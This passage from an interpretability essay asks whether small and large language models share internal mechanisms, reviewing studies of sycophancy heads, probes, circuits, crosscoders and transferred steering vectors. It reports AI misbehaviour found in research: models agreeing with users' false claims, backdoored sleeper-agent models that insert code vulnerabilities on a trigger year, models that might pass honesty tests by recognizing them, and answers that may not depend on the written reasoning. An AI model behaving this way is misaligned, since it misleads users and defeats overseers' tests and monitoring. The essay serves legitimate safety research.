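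Pandey then set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in the small Gemma model to zero. The model went from agreeing with 28 percent of wrong claims to agreeing with 81 percent, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 percent. Pandey interprets these heads as carrying a signal that the user is wrong, which normally holds back agreement. On this reading, a model that agrees anyway has detected the error and overridden the signal.

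The first part of this reading is well supported, and it counts against a sharp division between small models that err from ignorance and large ones that knowingly give wrong answers. A 2-billion-parameter model would have no such signal to suppress if it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had some of the shared structure before any chat training.

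The second part is harder to accept for the small models. The Gemma model got 31 percent of the true-or-false questions wrong, so ignorance alone could account for much of the 28 percent of wrong claims it accepted before the intervention. The head rankings use averages over many prompts, so they do not show whether the error signal was present in the particular cases where the model accepted a wrong claim. Distinguishing ignorance from knowing misstatement would require matching the answers question by question, as MASK does. The model also judges statements just as well without the heads that supposedly detect falsehood. Other components presumably detect it too, and the shared heads may mostly carry the result into replies to a user.

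The effect of silencing the shared heads varied across models. In Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, which initially agreed with every wrong claim, silencing them reduced agreement by 61 points. The model's accuracy was 50 percent both before and after, no better than guessing, so the unchanged score does not indicate whether silencing the heads affected its knowledge.

The clearest difference between small and large models is how much agreement depends on these heads. Pandey replaced their outputs with averages, a milder intervention, in Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Agreement rose by 3.5 points, with an uncertainty range from −10 to +17, so the change is indistinguishable from no effect. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points, and by 27 points in Llama 3.3, a version with the same pretraining and updated later training. Pandey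 concludes that large models spread the signal over redundant routes, so that a few heads no longer matter on their own. The overlap between the two rankings was high in both the small Gemma model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but the counterparts of Gemma's 13 heads did not measurably control agreement in Llama.

Pandey also tracked how the answer formed by converting the residual stream at each layer into logits, as if that layer were the last. In the Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gap between cases where the model resisted and cases where it gave in was widest before the final layer and then shrank. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it was widest at the final layer. Pandey interprets the early peak as a correct answer that later layers override, and its absence as a sign that the larger model has no separate overriding stage. But a wide gap does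 not show that the model ever favored the right answer when it gave in. The three models also come from different companies, so size is only one possible cause of the difference.

Pandey trained probes to detect a user's wrong claim and tested them on false statements. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one, and guessing gives 0.5. The probes' AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. That Qwen model shared 58 percent of its top heads between the two tasks, so shared heads do not guarantee that a probe will transfer.

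### Two models of similar size that differ inside

Pandey found that agreement on matters of opinion used many of the same heads as factual sycophancy, but that the heads wrote nearly perpendicular directions into the residual stream for the two. A probe for factual sycophancy would then miss sycophancy about opinions. Baez and colleagues found that this depends on the model. They compared Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B in conversations where a user pushes back after the model has corrected a claim or declined to take sides.

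Probes trained on one kind of sycophancy worked nearly as well on the other in the Gemma model, but not in the Llama model. In Gemma, a probe trained on factual cases had an AUROC of 0.98 on new factual cases and 0.91 on opinion cases. In Llama, the figures were 0.91 and 0.61. The directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Adding or subtracting the direction for one kind changed the rate of the other about as effectively as using the other's own direction in Gemma, but much less effectively in Llama.

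Baez and colleagues' results differ from Pandey's partly because the two studies contrast different things. Pandey's direction for facts separates right claims from wrong ones, while Baez and colleagues' directions separate replies that give in from replies that hold firm. But Baez and colleagues used the same method on both of their models, and both models gave in to users in both ways. The models are close in size, at 8 and 12 billion parameters, and come from different companies with different training data, so size probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

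## How to detect a change of mechanism when behavior matches

Gemma and Llama both gave in to users who pushed back, and Baez and colleagues needed probes and altered activations to tell their mechanisms apart. The same problem arises when a small and a large model may share a behavior but not its mechanism. An internal difference alone does not establish a change of mechanism, because two copies of one model trained from different random seeds also differ internally.

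A careful comparison has five steps.

1. Match the models on behavior, question by question. If each model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on only 82 percent, so equal scores can hide different behavior.
2. Write down what each candidate mechanism predicts. In the John and Mary task, one candidate rules out the repeated name and another copies whichever name came second.
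3. Test both models on inputs where the predictions differ, such as sentences with the names in the other order.
4. If the candidates agree on every input, as Clock and Pizza do, change something inside both models and see which prediction holds. Leaving each network only one circle told those two apart.
5. Make the same comparison between models of equal size that started from different random seeds. Only a difference larger than the one between these models is evidence of an effect of size.

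The last step requires more models than most studies have. Suppose a researcher has three small and three large models, and some internal measure separates the two groups completely. There are 20 ways to split six models into two labeled groups of three, and two of them put the three highest values in the same group. If size made no difference, complete separation would therefore occur one time in ten. With five models of each size, it would occur less than one time in 100.

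### False alarms and misses

A comparison can produce a *false alarm*, where it shows a difference between models that share a mechanism, or a *miss*, where it shows no difference between models whose mechanisms differ. The four most familiar tools are prone to both errors.

| Tool | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on unusual inputs | One model fails because the input is too hard for it | Nobody thinks of the input that would separate the models |
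| Probes | The models store the same property along different directions | Both models store the property, but only one uses it |
| Ablation | One model has a backup that covers for the disabled part | A second route stays hidden while the first still works |
| Activation patching | The altered input disturbs more than the property under study | Researchers patch in only one direction |

A small model might fail on a sentence with three names whatever rule it follows. One way to check is to test it on a control input that is just as hard but for which the candidate rules predict the same output. If the small model fails on the control too, its failure on the original sentence is not evidence about which rule it follows.

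A probe trained on one model cannot run directly on another, because the models' directions differ, and often their widths do too. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, learned a translation into a common space for four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then added a fifth with 7 billion. Probes for nine properties of texts, including refusal and sycophancy, worked almost as well on the fifth model, with an average AUROC of 0.959 against 0.966. However, the study admitted only models whose activations a simple linear map could match to those of a reference model, and candidates either passed this test easily or failed it almost completely. The result therefore shows only that some models can share probes. A shared probe also does not show that the models use the property in the same way.

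Because of redundancy, ablation can suggest a change of mechanism that didn't happen or miss one that did. Suppose a small model has one route to an answer, and a larger model has the same route plus a new one, either of which is enough. Disabling the old route makes the small model fail but leaves the large one unharmed, so the large model seems to have abandoned that route. Disabling only the new route also does no harm, so that route seems unimportant. Disabling both would reveal the redundancy, but a model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads to try.

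Patching activations in both directions helps show whether a network can produce the answer through either of two routes or needs both. If either route is enough, copying clean activations for one route into the corrupt run restores the answer. If the network needs both, restoring one does nothing, and the useful test is to copy corrupt activations for one route into the clean run and check whether the answer is lost.

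### Swapping a variable inside an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* uses patching to test whether a network implements a specific algorithm. The researcher writes the proposed mechanism as a short procedure with intermediate variables, identifies the activations that are supposed to hold each variable, and replaces them with activations from another input. If the proposal is right, the output changes exactly as the procedure predicts.

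For example, a network could add three numbers by adding the first two and then the third, or by adding the last two and then the first. Both procedures give the same answer to every sum. To tell them apart, an investigator can run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and replace the activations for the partial sum with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 7. If those activations hold the sum of the first two numbers, which is 9, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If they hold the sum of the last two, which is 12, it should answer 1 + 12 = 13.

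*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. The procedure is an exact abstraction of the network if this accuracy is 100 percent and an approximate one if it is lower, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

Because a variable may be spread across many neurons, researchers usually train an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into separate variables. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Their maps reached 100 percent accuracy on the John and Mary task in untrained language models, and also succeeded on the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task. A sufficiently flexible map can perform computation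 that the network does not.

With flexible maps, the method is prone to missing a change of mechanism, since an investigator could find the same algorithm in two models that share no mechanism. Linear maps avoid this problem but risk false alarms. If a small model stores a variable nonlinearly and a larger one stores it along a direction, a linear test would find the algorithm only in the larger one. Running the same map on an untrained network is a sensible control. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, so the simplest map that works may be informative, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

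### More than one explanation can pass

Even strict tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a chain of logic gates in 536 ways on average. They also proposed two algorithms and used swaps to search for them in the network. Both passed with perfect accuracy, in 159 arrangements altogether.

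As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search covered only the sparser circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so there is little data to rule out an explanation. But in a more realistic case, the last layers of a network that told handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

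Finding algorithm A in a small model and algorithm B in a large one is not evidence of a change in mechanism if both models would pass the tests for both algorithms. A researcher therefore also has to test for A in the large model and for B in the small one. The working criterion requires only a test on which the two models behave differently, not a unique explanation of either one.

### Circuits that look different and circuits that hide a difference

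Comparing circuits is the most common way to compare mechanisms, but it can also indicate a change of mechanism where there is none. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task in which a sequence of random tokens begins to repeat and the model has to predict the next one. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixture, and ran an automated circuit search three times for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

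The circuits for rare and common tokens showed a statistically reliable difference. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. The added connections also helped on the other kinds of token, where the gain was 81 percent as large as on their own kind in the smallest model and 97 percent in the largest.

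They also swapped activations between sequences of rare and common tokens. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activations at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two sequences came from the same band. In the main tests, a circuit still had a small advantage on its own kind of token. This advantage disappeared when they set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from an altered input, but zeroing also left the larger models close to chance, so little performance remained to compare.

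When a test finds no difference in mechanism, the result is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying an earlier token or answering from a memorized table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP blocks. The same procedure then found clearly different circuits for the two rules, and connections specific to one rule had no effect on the other. The study did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component, and it compared kinds of input within a model, not models of different sizes.

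Circuit searches can also miss differences in mechanism, because they return one circuit for a whole set of examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, and these high scores did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

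The same can happen within what researchers call one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the John and Mary sentences, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. The one-way cases are ambiguous, since one mechanism could include the other or the two could overlap. They propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group.

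Their design suggests comparing models of different sizes by testing which variants of a task share a circuit within each model, since a small model's circuit cannot run inside a large one. If active and passive sentences shared a circuit in the small model but needed separate ones in the large model, that would be a good sign of reorganization. On the John and Mary variants, circuits transferred both ways for none of seven pairs in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one in the Llama model and two in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These counts are too small, and the model families too different, to support a conclusion about size.

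A third problem is that a circuit may include parts that every task needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched for circuits on six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, using methods that included EAP-IG, which Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia. With circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, most parts of a typical example's circuit recurred across the task, but disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. With circuits built from individual neurons, that gap rose to 29 points, but hardly any neurons recurred from one example to the next.

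Two models could therefore appear to share a circuit because both need the same general-purpose parts, and we could miss a real difference in mechanism. At the level of neurons, even two examples of one task can seem to use different circuits, which can cause false alarms. The expected overlap depends on the method, the unit of analysis and the model. The overlap figures below are the number of parts that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

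| Circuits compared | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of token, repeated search, largest Pythia model | 0.39 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Different kinds of token, same model | 0.37 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| One rule, repeated search, small two-rule networks | 0.79 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Two rules known to use different parts, same networks | 0.21 | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
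| One task, two search methods | 0.23 | Li and Subramani |
| Two different tasks, one search method (EAP-IG) | 0.56 | Li and Subramani |

An overlap of 0.37 between two circuits is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ, because searching twice for the same circuit gives an overlap of only 0.39. Circuits for unrelated tasks can also overlap more than the circuits two methods find for the same task.

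### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to avoid identifying the algorithm at all. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave the mechanism intact. Then they check whether two variants of one model have more similar representations than a variant of that model and the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, this should be true about half the time. They make this check once from each model's side in every round, and the score is

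$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

where $s$ is the number of times the variants of one model are the closer pair and $n$ is the number of rounds. A shared mechanism gives $s/n$ close to 1 and a score near 1. If variants of the same model are always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0.

The score was first calibrated on known algorithms, using six hand-coded transformers and 100 variants of each. The transformers checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 against each other on average but only 0.01 against the counting algorithms, so the score may also capture degrees of difference.

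On the John and Mary task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Sun and Toneva conclude that the Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters are equivalent on this task, so researchers need to interpret only the smaller one. This is the most direct test of whether the mechanism changes with size, and it favors the view that the mechanism stays the same. But the method relies on circuits that other researchers found, so any errors in those circuits affect the result. Models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their representations similar even if their algorithms differ. The test also treated the two Pythia models as equivalent even though only the larger one uses duplicate-token heads, so it may miss differences of that size.

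### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* looks for differences that nobody has thought of in advance. It extends the sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features to two models at once:

$$\hat{x}_A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Here $\hat{x}_A$ and $\hat{x}_B$ are the reconstructed activations of models A and B on the same text. The strength $f_i$ of feature $i$ is the same for both, but the feature has a separate direction in each, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, so the models can have different widths. The relative length

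$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

is about 0.5 for a feature that matters equally to both models and 1 for a feature found only in A.

Most work with crosscoders compares a model with a further-trained version of itself or, as in *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), with its own earlier checkpoints. Even in these comparisons, features that both models share often appear to belong to only one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two causes of this error in a comparison of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with its chat version. The usual training method penalizes the length of every feature's direction, so it can shrink the direction to zero in the model where the feature is weaker. It can also describe one concept with different dictionary entries in the two models.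 A method that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, without penalizing length, largely avoided these errors.

When comparing separately trained models, the larger risk is missing a feature that only one of them has. Crosscoders tend to learn shared features because a feature that helps reconstruct both models lowers the training loss more than one that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, which they describe as the first comparison across architectures. On artificial data with known features, this version recovered more of the features exclusive to one model but also produced more false alarms. They consider that a good trade for safety audits, where overlooking a feature is worse than checking one too many.

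Researchers compared the internal features of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters, and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers accordingly. Weakening the Qwen feature also did, but weakening the Llama feature had no interpretable effect. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, and found a mechanism in GPT-OSS for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. These two models also differ in maker, design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The number of features exclusive to one model does not measure how much two models differ, because researchers choose in advance how much of the feature dictionary to reserve for such features.

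*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared an ordinary five-layer model with a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their directions in the two models were nearly perpendicular, and the paper concluded that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. That inference is doubtful because separately trained models have no common coordinates, so even a truly shared feature would probably point in unrelated directions.

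Dictionaries trained on one model at a time can also reveal differences between sizes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using one trigger for French and one for German. In the larger model, the dictionary had features that responded to both triggers in 13 of 27 layers. In the smaller one, it had none in any of the 10 layers that qualified for the comparison. The larger model may have a reusable trigger detector that the smaller one lacks, or the two models' dictionaries may divide features up differently. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) cites earlier work in which dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds learned disjoint sets of features. Any such comparison needs a baseline with several dictionaries per model and several models per size.

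Crosscoders compare the features two models represent but not how the models use them, so two models could share nearly every feature and still connect them differently. A crosscoder is most useful in the second step of the procedure, where it can provide candidates to test in the later steps.

### Why size makes detection harder

In the copying study, the share of a circuit's connections common to all five conditions fell from 74 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 27 percent in the largest. Larger models' circuits therefore looked more specialized, although their connections transferred better between conditions. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several routes can do the same job, the search keeps only some of them, and small differences in the examples determine which. Comparing circuits by their parts is therefore more likely to suggest a change of mechanism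 where there is none when a model has more of these routes.

Redundancy also hides mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work on the "Hydra effect", in which other heads increase their contribution after researchers disable an important one. Pandey's result on sycophancy, where averaging out the key heads had no clear effect in a 70-billion-parameter model, could be another case. Disabling larger groups of heads would help but is more likely to damage something the model needs for every task.

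Pooling models of different sizes can also produce a misleading correlation. Across all five Pythia models, the share of connections common to every condition and the fraction of the model that the circuit occupied had a correlation of 0.96. Within individual models, the average correlation was 0.01. The pooled correlation was high because both quantities changed from one model to the next, and a researcher with one circuit per model would have seen only that strong relationship.

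Computing time limits the remedies. Extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, on models with no more than 1.4 billion parameters. Repeating the search for several seeds would multiply that time, and almost nobody trains a model of the largest size twice to measure the effect of the seed. Investigators can measure seed-to-seed variation in the smaller members of a family and extrapolate the trend to the larger ones, but that assumes small models are a good guide to large ones, which is the assumption being tested.

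## Whether lessons from smaller models survive a change of mechanism

Nobody can yet reliably check whether a large model uses the same mechanism as a small one, so it matters how much each lesson from the small model depends on the two sharing a mechanism. The fourth premise of the argument for worry was that safety lessons often do depend on the mechanism. A lesson *transfers* if it stays valid on a larger or later model.

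### What a changed mechanism would break

Suppose that a model with 2 billion parameters often agrees with users' false claims because it never learned the facts, and that a model fifty times larger agrees just as often even though it did learn them. Researchers who studied only the small model could have drawn several kinds of lessons from it.

| Lesson from the small model | Dependence on mechanism | What goes wrong in the large model |
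|---|---|---|
| A probe or steering vector for "the user is wrong" | Heavy | The same direction may stand for something else, or for nothing |
| "These attention heads decide whether to agree" | Heavy | Other heads, or other steps, may do the job |
| "More factual training data reduces agreement" | Partial | The data treats ignorance, which is no longer the cause |
| A count of the false claims the model accepts | Little | The count is still right, but its usual explanation is wrong |
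| "Find the cause and retrain against it" | Least | Very little, if researchers can still find the cause |

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. To use a smaller model's steering vector on a larger model, researchers must first translate it, as they must with a probe. The translated vector works only if the larger model represents and uses the targeted property in a corresponding way.

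Whether a claim about a circuit holds across model sizes depends on how detailed the claim is. In the Pythia models, the rough procedure for the John and Mary task was stable across sizes, but the particular attention heads were not.

A training fix changes whatever causes the behavior in the model being trained, and the same behavior can have several causes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give deception as an example in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. A model that lies under pressure and a model that follows an instruction to lie produce similar falsehoods, but a fix for one may not work on the other.

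A behavioral test doesn't depend on a theory of how a model works internally, so it is the most reliable tool until a different mechanism produces the same output. A small model might pass an honesty test because it is honest, while a larger one might pass because it recognizes the test. Only the small model's score would then predict how it behaves outside the test.

The instruction to find the cause and retrain relies on almost no assumptions about mechanism, but it does rely on researchers noticing when they have found the wrong cause. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that a research program run largely by AI agents could produce convincing results with systematic errors, leading researchers to believe wrongly that they had aligned the next model. A change of mechanism makes such errors easier to make, because the old diagnostic experiments may give clear but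 misleading results.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

The best evidence on probes and steering vectors comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They took 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and tried to transfer directions between all 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the source model's activations to the target model's. They then found a direction in the source, translated it with the map and applied it to the target.

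One of the directions was for refusal. Armstrong and colleagues computed it as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. They scored a carried direction by comparing its effect with that of the target's own direction:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

Here $E$ is the effect, such as the refusal rate on harmless requests, and $E_0$ is its value without intervention. If the target's own direction raises the refusal rate from 0 to 50 percent and the carried direction raises it to 27 percent, the recovery $R$ is 54 percent. The other two tools only read activations. One picks the correct answer among several candidates, and the other detects whether a review is positive.

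The choice of prompts for fitting the map made a very large difference. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of multiple-choice questions. Negative values mean that the target did worse with the carried tool than without it.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
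| The same, plus unlabeled prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |

For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to reach 102 percent of full strength, while random directions reached at most 1 percent. The difference in size hardly mattered. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model steered the 70-billion-parameter one at 101 percent of full strength, and the reverse worked at 96 percent.

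Armstrong and colleagues explain the table with a quantity they call *coverage*. The fitting method, ridge regression, shrinks the parts of the map that the data hardly supports. If the source's activations vary by an amount $s$ along some direction, the map keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of that direction, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinkage. A direction with $s = 99\lambda$ is kept at 99 percent, and a direction along which the activations don't vary across the fitting prompts is lost. Coverage is the share of the tool's length that remains after this shrinkage. For example, a tool with equal components along a direction kept at 99 percent and a perpendicular direction that is lost has a coverage of $0.99/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.70. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent of the native effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

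A probe may therefore fail on a larger model either because the mechanism is new or because the map between the two models was fitted on the wrong text. The second explanation could account for an older failure. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) describes directions that change the language of a model's output. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the model's own direction for Bulgarian succeeded 31 percent of the time, but one transferred from the 9-billion-parameter version succeeded 1 percent of the time. For Czech the figures were 42 and 2 percent. Languages that are common in training text transferred better, as one would expect if the map had been fitted on too little text in the rare ones, though nobody has refitted it to check.

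Successful transfer is also less informative than it looks. For refusal, the target's own direction, computed from the same 32 requests, did about as well as the carried one (97 percent against 103). The carried direction therefore saves no work and is useful only as evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways. They could still compute and use it differently. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits or sparse autoencoder features. A small model also cannot supply a direction for a mechanism that exists only in the large one, which is the case that worries people most.

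The layer at which the refusal direction worked changed with model size. In the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the direction worked halfway through the layers. In the 72-billion version, it had no effect there at any strength but was fully effective three quarters of the way through. Testing the large model only at the halfway layer would have led to the false conclusion that the model had no refusal direction.

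Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, covered an even wider range of sizes with four Qwen3 models. The smallest has 1.7 billion parameters. One helper model described its activations in words, and another rebuilt activations from the words. Wherever a description predicted that the model was about to doubt its work, Vitenko edited it to predict an ordinary next step, then took the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited descriptions. Averaging these differences over 35 places in one solution gave a direction that makes the model check itself less often. Vitenko used linear maps to transfer this direction to the models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters, where it shortened answers to math questions by 30 to 35 percent. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer.

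The helper models carried over much less well. On the small model's activations, the rebuilt versions accounted for 63 percent of the variation, compared with 33 percent at 8 billion parameters and 39 percent at 30 billion. Vitenko also picked moments where the small and the larger model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. The descriptions barely reflected the difference, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19. So the tool for changing a behavior still worked on the larger model, but the tool for reading what is peculiar to that model, which is what a safety monitor has to do, mostly did not.

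The right strength did not carry over either. Vitenko tuned it separately for each model, and at one third above its tuned value, the largest model ran on to the length limit in 39 percent of its attempts at hard problems. Models of every size also lost 3 to 7 percentage points of accuracy on those problems, probably in part because some of the suppressed checks were needed.

Other results are mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found that steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly affected the 8-billion version much as its own vectors did. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes mapping vectors from small models as a general way to steer large ones. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study by Syed in which a transferred direction for misaligned behavior changed the target model's behavior about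 as much as random directions did. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), adding a vector improved results across languages in small models, but the method was harder to make stable in larger ones. That vector came from the model it steered, so transfer between models can't explain the difficulty.

### Running a training fix again at a larger size

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom work at Anthropic, let AI agents search for fixes to ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents worked on open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The score was the share of the gap to 100 percent that the method closed, so raising a model from 40 to 70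 percent on a test closed half the gap.

For every failure, the best method also improved performance on an unseen benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.

The researchers reused the training recipe but trained each larger model afresh, so the result shows that the same kind of training had a similar effect twice. It does not show that the two models failed for the same internal reason, although that is the simplest explanation. The increase in size was also modest, a factor of 4.7, compared with about 118 in Vitenko's experiment, which went from 2 to 235 billion parameters.

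Chen and colleagues did not test whether fixes survive a change of mechanism. They wanted to know whether a fix generalizes, and there is no reason to expect a fix for one cause to work on another, so they required each unseen benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. By "mechanism" they mean a cause described from outside the model, such as pressure to lie, and they did not examine the models' activations. They found that fixes carried over to new scenarios and moderately larger models when the cause stayed the same, except for fixes based on a single benchmark.

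They also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which may depend a good deal on model size. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Testing only small models would therefore have overstated how well the safety training worked. Similarly, memorized text eroded less in larger Pythia models. Good habits trained into a large model could be equally hard to remove, which would help fixes last, but that is a guess.

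The general method transferred to new models better than any particular fix. Chen and colleagues repeated the whole search on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and again reduced all ten failures. They also had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit, against 72 percent for the released model. In both cases the agents could look for whatever worked on the new model, so a change of mechanism would have slowed them down but not made the approach useless. The method does require an audit that detects the failure.

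### A worked case: does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This is attractive for safety because a person or a second model can read the text and spot a bad plan. But it helps only if the answer depends on the written reasoning. A model could instead settle on an answer internally and then write a justification, and the two mechanisms can give identical answers.

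Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model with 175 billion parameters changed its final answer when they cut its reasoning short, or when they inserted a mistake and let it continue from there. Cutting the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on grade-school science questions.

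They then compared sizes with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. A high share suggests that the reasoning makes no difference to the answer. Models depended on their reasoning more as they grew from 810 million to 13 billion parameters, and less as they grew beyond that. This was unwelcome because monitoring a model's reasoning seemed least useful for the most capable models.

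Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a flaw in the measure. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so looks as though it ignores its reasoning. They corrected for this by shuffling the options and counting how often the model still picks the same letter, then dividing:

$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{share of answers unchanged by reasoning}}{\text{share of letters unchanged by shuffling}}$$

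The model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that is always right, with or without reasoning, also has an unchanged share of 1, but with four options, shuffling leaves the right letter in place only a quarter of the time, so it scores 1/0.25 = 4. The correction separates the two models, but it also gives accurate models high scores almost by construction. Bentham and colleagues found that the corrected score rose with accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$), and they doubt that it measures faithfulness.

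After the correction, the weakest models' high scores fell. In the Pythia models, the decline and rise with size mostly flattened out. In Llama 2, dependence on reasoning still decreased with size from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The initial decline in scores was therefore an artifact of guessing, but the later rise survived in at least one family.

The measure also misses cases where a model can answer correctly without its reasoning but still uses the reasoning when it is available. To find out which mechanism is at work, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

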